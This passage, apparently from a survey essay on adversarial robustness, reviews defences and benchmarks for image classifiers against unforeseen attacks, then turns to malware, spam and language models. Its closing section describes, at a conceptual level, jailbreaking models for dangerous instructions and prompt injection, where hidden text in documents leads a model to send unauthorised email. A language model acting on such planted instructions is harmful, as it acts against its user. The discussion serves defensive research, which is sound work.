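The reason is easiest to see for a linear classifier. Let $s$ be the lead of the correct class over another class, and suppose that a change $v$ alters this lead by the inner product $\langle u, v\rangle$, where $u$ holds the sensitivity to each pixel value. An attacker with an L1 budget $\epsilon_1$ does best by spending all of it on the most sensitive value, which lowers the lead by $\epsilon_1\|u\|_\infty$. With an L-infinity budget $\epsilon_\infty$, the attacker changes every value in the harmful direction and lowers the lead by $\epsilon_\infty\|u\|_1$. If the classifier withstands both, then $s$ is at least as large as each of these amounts.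 Furthermore,

$$\|u\|_2^2 = \sum_i u_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i |u_i| \cdot \sum_i |u_i| = \|u\|_\infty \|u\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{s}{\epsilon_1}\cdot\frac{s}{\epsilon_\infty}$$

An L2 change of size $r$ lowers the lead by at most $r\|u\|_2$, so no L2 change smaller than $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ can alter the classifier's prediction. The same argument for a general $p$ gives a safe radius of $\epsilon_1^{1/p}\,\epsilon_\infty^{1-1/p}$, which equals $\epsilon_1$ at $p = 1$ and approaches $\epsilon_\infty$ as $p$ grows. A ReLU network is linear on each of many convex pieces of the input space, so the argument also holds for these networks wherever both balls fit inside one piece.

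For a CIFAR-10 picture, suppose the guarantees cover L1 changes of up to 2 and L-infinity changes of up to 2/255. The safe L2 radius is then 0.125. The largest L2 ball inside the L1 ball has a radius of 0.036, and the largest inside the L-infinity ball has a radius of 0.008, so the two guarantees together cover much larger L2 changes than either does alone.

This result settles the question of the unknown metric only when the defender knows that the attacker will use some Lp norm with $p \geq 1$ and a small enough budget. Turning one black pixel white is a change of L1 size 3, which exceeds the budget in the example, and slightly rotating a photograph exceeds it by far more.

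### Limiting how far the outputs can move

A defender can also try to make the network less sensitive to changes in general. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal formalize this idea. Their source threat model $S$ is the set of perturbations used in training, and their target threat model $T$ is the set the attacker uses. They call the attacker unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. The defender can measure the loss under $S$ and wants to know how much larger it can be under $T$.

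They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a final step that turns features into class scores. The variation of $h$ over a perturbation set $N$ is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Their bound then reads

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

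Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the class scores can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The worst picture in $S(x)$ and the worst picture in $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their features differ by at most the variation. Their losses therefore differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the variation.

The right-hand side contains $T$, which the defender doesn't know. To address this, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal use an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation over $T$ given the variation over $S$, for every feature extractor the defender might learn. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over $S$ also tightens the limit on the variation over $T$.

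Whether an expansion function exists depends on how the source and target sets of changes are related. If a network has a single feature that is proportional to brightness, tripling the allowed change in brightness triples the variation. But suppose the source contains only changes in brightness, the target also contains rotations, and some possible feature responds only to rotation. That feature has no variation over the source but could have any amount over the target, so no expansion function exists. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that one exists between Lp balls for linear feature extractors, provided that no direction affects the features vastly more than another. They say it is unclear whether the same holds for neural networks.

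In 315 saved versions of networks trained on L2 changes of up to 0.5, also allowing L-infinity changes of 8/255 multiplied the variation by at most 16. Starting from L-infinity changes of 8/255, adding L2 changes of 0.5 did not increase the variation. These results cover only particular networks, but the theorem requires a limit that holds for every network the training could produce.

The practical method, variation regularisation, adds the variation over the source to the training loss with a weight $\lambda$:

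$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The table shows its effect on one type of network. The union covers the source, L-infinity changes of up to 12/255, L2 changes of up to 1, spatial changes and recolouring. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and source | Union, without the penalty | Union, with it | Unaltered pictures, without | Unaltered pictures, with |
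|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 2.5% | 12.6% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| ImageNette, L-infinity | 25.7% | 31.8% | 80.6% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 2.4% | 3.5% | 54.9% | 49.0% |

The penalty also makes perceptually trained models more robust to LPA. With a training bound of 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under LPA rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, but union accuracy on the four other attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

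The theory limits the gap between two losses, not the losses themselves. A network that gives every picture the same label has no variation and therefore no gap, but it is useless. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal acknowledge that the bounds can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack. The results still support the general idea that a less sensitive network withstands more kinds of change, though it is somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures.

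### Updating the model after a new attack appears

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues study a defender who learns of new attacks one after another and can update a model already in use. The defender has a grace period to respond to each attack, during which the model's loss must stay within a loose limit. After that, the loss must stay within a stricter limit.

One method trains a network against the attacks known at the start, then fine-tunes it (continues the training briefly) whenever a new attack appears. Naive fine-tuning makes the network lose its earlier robustness. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 changes had 69.7% accuracy under them, but only 45.5% after fine-tuning on the spatial attack alone. A further update on L-infinity changes alone restored accuracy under L2 changes but reduced accuracy under the spatial attack from 54.5% to 11.2%.

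To limit this, they penalise the largest distance between the network's class scores for the original picture and for an altered one. The supporting theorem resembles the one from 2022 but no longer requires one perturbation set to contain the other. With the penalty, accuracy under L2 changes fell only to 62.2% after the spatial update, and accuracy under the spatial attack only to 47.3% after the L-infinity update.

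The next table compares results on all four attacks after the network has been trained against them in the order L2, spatial, L-infinity and recolouring. The last row is for a network trained from scratch against all four. The totals are the sum of the hours for each stage.

| Method | Union accuracy | Last update | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the newest attack only | 2.5% | 3.1 hours | 16.1 hours |
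| One known attack per batch | 29.4% | 2.3 hours | 15.7 hours |
| One known attack per batch, with the penalty | 34.9% | 3.4 hours | 26.9 hours |
| Worst of all known attacks | 36.0% | 8.5 hours | 26.8 hours |
| Start anew on the worst of all four | 37.4% | 61.1 hours | 61.1 hours |

In the same total time, the worst-attack method ended with slightly better results without the penalty than with it. The penalty is more useful when speed matters, since an attacker can exploit the weakness until the update is finished. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

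The penalty had its largest effect before any update. The penalised network, trained only on L2 changes, had 48.2% accuracy under the spatial attack, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. Its union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.3%, and the three later updates added less than four points. For a defender who expects unknown attacks, the initial training may matter more than the updates.

All the updates assume that the defender has noticed the new attack and can reproduce it. This is easy for a published attack, but harder when the defender has only a few examples from a live system and must turn them into a program that can attack millions of training pictures.

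### An unknown budget and an unknown kind of change

The adjustable network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* uses its budget input $\epsilon$ to rescale and shift the activations $F(x)$ in its layers:

$$(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon)$$

A small extra network that computes $\Gamma$ and $B$ adds 4.6% to the number of parameters. Averaged over five budgets from 0 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adjustable network classified 74.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 69.8% for a network trained only at 8/255. The average falls to 73.1% if the adjustable network is always set for a budget of 8/255, so a defender who doesn't know the true budget loses little accuracy.

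According to the abstract, this network matches or surpasses a full set of specialised ones. That is roughly true on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, where the best specialised network did better in nine of ten comparisons. With the larger of two architectures and a budget of 8/255, the adjustable network had 21.8% accuracy, compared with 39.6% for the best specialised one.

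A network can interpolate between budgets such as 4/255 and 8/255 because they are values on a single scale. Metrics have no such order, so a defender who does not know what the attacker will change cannot account for a rotation by entering a value of $\epsilon$.

A study of malware detection shows that protection can drop sharply when an attack makes a different kind of change from the one used in training. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector that turns Windows programs into pictures, classifies them with a neural network and adapts every month to new malware. They used two attacks. PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used in training, takes repeated gradient steps to change every value of the picture by up to 2/255 or 8/255. MalGuise edits the program itself, redirecting some of its function calls through added code that has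 no effect and then makes the original call. The program still works, and the picture changes in only a few places.

PGD evaded the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise evaded it 13% of the time. Training against either attack protected well against that attack. The best PGD defences cut PGD's evasion rate to between 2% and 5% at the smaller budget, and the two MalGuise defences cut MalGuise's rate to 5% and 3%. But PGD still evaded the detectors trained on MalGuise every time.

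The evidence is weaker in the other direction. The introduction states that PGD training offers no protection against MalGuise, but the detailed results state only that it does not consistently improve robustness. At thresholds that flag 1% or 2% of harmless programs, nearly all the PGD-trained detectors did no better against MalGuise than the undefended detector, and some did worse. MalGuise rarely succeeded in the first place, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement.

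Li and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the shape of the changes, since PGD spreads tiny changes over the whole picture while MalGuise concentrates its changes in a few places. Sharma and Chen's attack on the MNIST network exploited a similar difference. Protection was narrow even within PGD. One defence let through 70% of attacks at 8/255 when trained at 2/255, but only 9% when trained at 8/255. The study didn't train any detector on both kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether one model could withstand both.

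### Measuring robustness to attacks nobody trained on

Testing a defence against unforeseen attacks requires attacks that differ from the usual ones and a fair way to compare their strengths. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built such a test, ImageNet-UA, from six attacks. Versions of the L1 and elastic attacks already existed. The researchers designed the other four for the test, and these change JPEG compression values or add fog, snow or a striped texture. The attacker optimises details such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, and light optimised snow caused more errors than heavy random snow.

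Each attack runs at six strengths, because a defence that looks good against weak versions may collapse against strong ones. Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so the score for attack $A$ compares the tested model $M$ with networks trained against $A$ itself:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

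Acc is the model's accuracy at strength $\epsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on $A$ achieved at that strength. A score of 100 means the model does as well as if its designers had known the attack. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

In 2019, an ordinary network scored 14.0 against six unforeseen attacks. L-infinity training raised that score to 42.3 at most, and L2 training raised it to 50.7. Increasing the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 16 levels out of 255 improved the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the score against the unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A defender who chose between these budgets by L-infinity score would have picked the network that was weaker against the unforeseen attacks.

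Later work on ImageNet-UA, now credited to Kaufmann and colleagues, uses eight core attacks, including kaleidoscope and wood-grain patterns. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, compares defences against multiple attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues cite it for the finding that defences designed for unforeseen attacks are not highly robust across attacks.

Their own results from 2025 suggest that this had not changed much. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on L2 or L-infinity changes alone and tested them on twelve attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA at medium strength. Union accuracy was 0.1% after L2 training and 1.3% after L-infinity training. They also tried adding several penalties to the training, and with the best one, which limits how much random noise can move the class scores, union accuracy reached 8.4%. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel lists keeps about 75%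 accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget. The networks differ in size and training, but the gap suggests that much of the field's progress concerns a single known metric.

Union accuracy also falls as the list of attacks grows, because each added attack can only remove pictures from those counted as correct. Two networks may be equally good even if one has a union accuracy of 28% over four attacks and the other 8% over twelve. Averaging accuracy over the attacks avoids this problem but can hide a complete failure, as it did for the network with a union accuracy of 0.1% and an average of 44%.

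Another weakness of any fixed list is that designers know what is on it. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six attacks when using the test, but published attacks are useful training material. By 2025, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues were fine-tuning networks on the snow and kaleidoscope attacks, among others. They openly presented these as examples of attacks that a defender has discovered, but testing a network on attacks it was trained on can't show that it withstands unexpected ones.

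A designer can also adapt a defence to a list without training on it, by keeping the version that scores best on it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that are equally good against attacks in general, and their scores on the list differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above the average, even though it is no better than the others.

Protection against an unforeseen attack can depend heavily on the weight of the penalty used by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues. Their L2-trained network kept 48.2% accuracy under the spatial attack with a weight of 1, but only 17.4% in another experiment with a weight of 0.5. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases on unaltered pictures (89.4% and 89.6%) and under L2 changes (69.8% and 70.3%). A defender who looked only at those two measures would have had no reason to prefer the larger weight, and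 one who chose the weight by its spatial score could no longer call the spatial attack unforeseen.

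## Do real attackers have to stay imperceptible?

Most of the defences and tests so far limit the attacker to changes that are small in some metric, which makes sense if attackers have to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers rarely have to. They counted well over fifty papers on defences against small changes, many motivated by security. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if people could not tell the altered input from the original, and found no convincing case. The table lists the scenarios they found realistic.

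| Scenario | What limits the attacker | Must people miss the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming a pay-per-view fight past a copyright filter | Viewers must be able to follow the fight | No |
| Posting intimate pictures of someone to harass them | The person must be recognisable | No |
| Posting other prohibited pictures on social media | The prohibited content must still be visible | No |
| Sending spam | The message must deliver its advertisement | No |
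| Spreading malware | The program must still do its harm | No |
| Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | Only what the attacker can physically make | No |
| Giving a voice assistant a hidden command | A listener in the room must not get suspicious | No, but the sound must seem innocent |
| Entering an area despite a face-recognition ban | Guards must see an ordinary, uncovered face | No, but the face must seem real |

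The listener and the guards have no original to compare with, so the attacker can record a new sound or design a disguise from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues also criticise the examples that papers on small changes usually give, such as making a self-driving car miss a stop sign. An attacker could cover the sign or knock it over without knowing any machine learning. Practitioners seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) describes the usual threat model as "unmotivating" to them and cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but found the subject futuristic.

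The objection rests on a 2018 search that found no good example, so a single one would weaken it. Such an example would need someone who has both versions of the input, would object to any difference, and still leaves the decision to the machine. This is possible but seems unusual. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible change can help attackers escape blame or use the attack for longer. But if an invisible change fails, these attackers can use a visible one instead.

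To see how a defence against small changes handles such attackers, they tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues on changes that only had to leave the digit readable. When they altered only the background, away from the strokes, accuracy fell to 0%. When they drew lines across digits at random angles, the network made a mistake after a median of six tries. The background changes were too large for any usable Lp budget to cover, because an Lp ball of that size would also contain digits of other classes.

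### Small changes as a minimum test

Carlini and colleagues think research on worst-case changes is useful even without an attacker. A system that fails once in a billion random cases will pass a million random tests about 99.9% of the time, but a deliberate search might find the failure. Small changes also reveal a gap between machines and people that ordinary accuracy does not show.

The Lp ball also lets a program score a classifier without asking anyone to label the changed pictures, because pictures close to a labelled picture can inherit its label. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the Lp ball as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the metric directly and did not seem to carry over.

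Small-change robustness can still serve as a minimum test, as Carlini and colleagues argue. If the real attacker can make every small change, then $\mathcal{U}_{\text{small}}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{U}_{\text{real}}(x)$ for every input, and every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal{U}_{\text{small}}}(h) \le R_{\mathcal{U}_{\text{real}}}(h)$$

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls Lp robustness necessary but not sufficient. But the inequality depends on the attacker's access. An attacker can set every pixel by uploading an image file, but not by putting a sticker on a road sign.

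Choosing a defence by this test can also make a system easier to attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, a network with ordinary training misclassified 5.2% of unaltered pictures, and one with L-infinity training misclassified 13.2%. This attacker would need about 19 attempts on average against the undefended network and about 8 against the defended one.

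Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh such errors. He argued that their weight depends on how often an attacker is present and how easily the attacker can find and repeat an error. On the same CIFAR-10 figures, if a share $q$ of inputs comes from an attacker who stays within the L-infinity budget, the undefended network classifies $94.8(1-q)$ percent of inputs correctly and the defended one $86.8(1-q) + 49.0q$ percent. The defended network is better once $q$ exceeds about 14%, but the calculation changes if the attacker ignores the budget.

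### A contest with human judges

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no metric. They chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people can label such pictures reliably and modern networks can already achieve perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures. A picture entered the dataset only if every labeller agreed that it obviously showed one or the other.

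Defenders would publish their code and trained models. A model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, but it could abstain on the rest and on any picture an attacker submitted. Attackers could submit any picture, however they made it. A single picture would break the defence if all the human judges saw a bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the reverse. The first defence to survive 90 days would earn half the prize money, and successful attackers would get the other half.

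These rules avoid the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues identified, that specifying every label-preserving change is as hard as classifying perfectly, because the judges only have to label the pictures that attackers submit. For photographs, defenders could therefore know the limit before training as a rule in words, such as "people must still see a bird". They could pay people to label pictures, but they would have no formula that generates everything an attacker might submit. Surviving for 90 days would not prove a model safe, since the result depends on how many skilled attackers tried.

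Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up for their open contest with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that shifts and rotates the picture. The open contest would start once defences could reliably withstand these attacks. In 2018 the contest was still a proposal, and it is unclear whether it opened or anyone won the main prize.

Researchers later used the task. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a network trained on 30,000 bird and bicycle pictures with a version of TRADES. The network still recognised bicycles in pictures that an attack had altered until bird features were visible. The published examples are a small selection and come from one known type of attack.

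### Do people notice attacks that are meant to look natural?

Researchers who design attacks without an Lp limit often claim that the results look unmodified. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks with 346 people online. Three recolour photographs, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. All six targeted an ImageNet network adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

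Participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and understanding of the task. Each then rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 that one attack had altered, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw one picture at a time, without the original beside it. The study therefore measures whether a picture looks suspicious, as in the scenario with the guards, not whether people can tell it from the original.

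Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible only if the data show that the average ratings of altered and unaltered pictures differ by less than 0.2 points. They based this tolerance on how much the average for unaltered pictures varied between simulated groups of participants. An ordinary significance test would be misleading here, because a study with very few participants would rarely find a difference, and almost any attack would then look imperceptible.

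| Attack | Share of pictures that fooled the network | Average rating, unaltered | Average rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (recolouring) | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (recolouring) | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (recolouring) | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
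| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the network does not correlate with how well it escapes notice. But in their figures, the more effective attacks tended to be more obvious, which suggests a trade-off. The rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.71, although with only six attacks this could be chance.

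The participants knew that some pictures were modified and were looking for signs of it, so someone scrolling past might notice much less. The network's training may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes than they would need to fool an ordinary network. The study compares averages, but an attacker may need only one convincing picture. AdvPP fooled the network with about 240 of the 2,966 photographs, and an attacker could pick the most convincing of those.

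Automatic measures were a poor substitute for the participants. A combined score from eight measures ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its changes the most obvious. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings of individual pictures. The AI model GPT-4o rated 96% of the unaltered pictures as real but recognised only 29% of AdvPP's pictures as modified. Using GPT-4o costs at most about 5 dollars per attack, compared with about 215 pounds for a study with people, so it may be useful for a rough first check.

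### Sensor signals

For some inputs, the limit can come from the measuring equipment instead of human judgement. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider find the correct angle for bent crystals, which steer stray particles into an absorber. While a crystal rotates, two monitors record particle losses, and the network classifies successive windows of this two-channel signal.

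The signal contains electronic noise, which affects each channel separately, and beam fluctuations, which affect both together. Fink and colleagues allow a change at time $t$ in channel $c$ of the form

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\left(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c}\right), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\; |v_{t,c}| \le 1$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the channel within the window, $u_t$ is the shared part of the disturbance, and $v_{t,c}$ is the separate part. They chose the two numbers from the noise in normal recordings, as a cautious upper bound on plausible sensor disturbances.

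The processing chain limits the changes further. Before the network sees a window, a program rescales each channel to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a window held just two readings, and they differed, the rescaled values would always be −1 and 1. An attack that then changed −1 to −0.9 would create an input that no signal could produce.

Standard attack software makes this mistake if it works on the rescaled values. In one such test, robust accuracy appeared to be 9.5%. When Fink and colleagues translated the changes back into the original signal and counted only those that were admissible there and still fooled the network, robust accuracy was 76.7%. It was 79.4% under an attack that respected the limits from the start, compared with 93.9% accuracy on unaltered windows. The minimum-test argument does not hold here because the small ball around the rescaled window contains impossible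 inputs, so the network's failure inside that ball is weak evidence about real disturbances.

The defender can state this limit before training and then train with it. Fine-tuning on admissible changes raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered windows.

Someone still has to choose a cut-off, even when the limit is based on physics. Under the usual bell-curve model, the noise in about three of the 1,260 readings in a full-length window would exceed a budget of three standard deviations. The choice matters because doubling the budget cut the original network's robust accuracy to 39.2%. The limit also describes natural disturbances, so an intruder who could rewrite the recorded data would not have to stay within it.

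### Software and text

Malware authors need a program that still does its harm, but they can rewrite it completely or start a new one. Carlini and colleagues agree that the change doesn't need to be small. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen program and change only a few of the features a detector measures.

The requirement that an altered program behave like the original is an exact limit, and a defender can state it in advance. It is harder to use, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. A defender can still run an altered program to check that it works, or train on rewrites that preserve behaviour by construction, like the redirected function calls in the study by Li and colleagues. The defender then has part of the perturbation set before training, but the missing part can matter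 a lot. In that study, training on pixel changes gave little or no protection against the redirected calls.

An attacker who changes text usually has to preserve its meaning. Counting changed words is a poor measure of this, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a good paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. Counting changed pixels fails in the same two ways. A spammer has even more freedom than other attackers, since any text that delivers the advertisement will do.

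A defender can state this limit before training, but only people can apply it reliably. Spammers have been attacking filters for decades, so defenders have plenty of real examples to train on. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to handle deliberately misspelled words, because spammers were already using them, and add that the filter would have made much less sense otherwise. Such a filter protects against a known tactic, which spammers can later change.

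### Prompts to language models

An attacker who wants dangerous instructions from a language model $g$ often has no original prompt to stay close to, and so no perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$. The requirement is instead that $g(z)$ lies outside a set $H$ of harmful outputs for every possible prompt $z$.

The input then has no limit to define, and the difficulty is in defining $H$ instead. Rando and colleagues note that "harmful" has no formal definition and that researchers often use another language model to classify outputs, although such judges are less reliable than people and may also be open to attack. People without expert knowledge can also struggle to tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. At training time, a defender has examples of harmful outputs and an imperfect judge, but not $H$ itself.

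In some cases, the harm is easier to define than the input. If a model reads documents from strangers, an attacker may hide instructions in them. A program can check whether the model then sends an email that its user did not authorise, but the hidden text can be almost anything. Rando and colleagues examined six areas of research on language-model security and found that bounding the attacks was a problem in five.

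Defences are also hard to evaluate. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless. The bird-or-bicycle contest ruled out such defences by requiring a minimum level of performance on a single test set, but a general-purpose model has no single task on which to set that minimum. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later team may not be able to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case.

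Some researchers think the problem is easier than image robustness, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to work out which label is right in context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so "never producing it" is hard to define or test. Others see the lack of artificial limits as a good sign, because it means researchers are finally working on the real problem.

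For work that aims at scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with exact definitions, such as Lp balls once provided for images. Researchers could, for example, allow the attacker only a bounded change to a given sentence. Results would then be comparable and defenders would know the limit before training, but a real attacker would have no reason to respect it.
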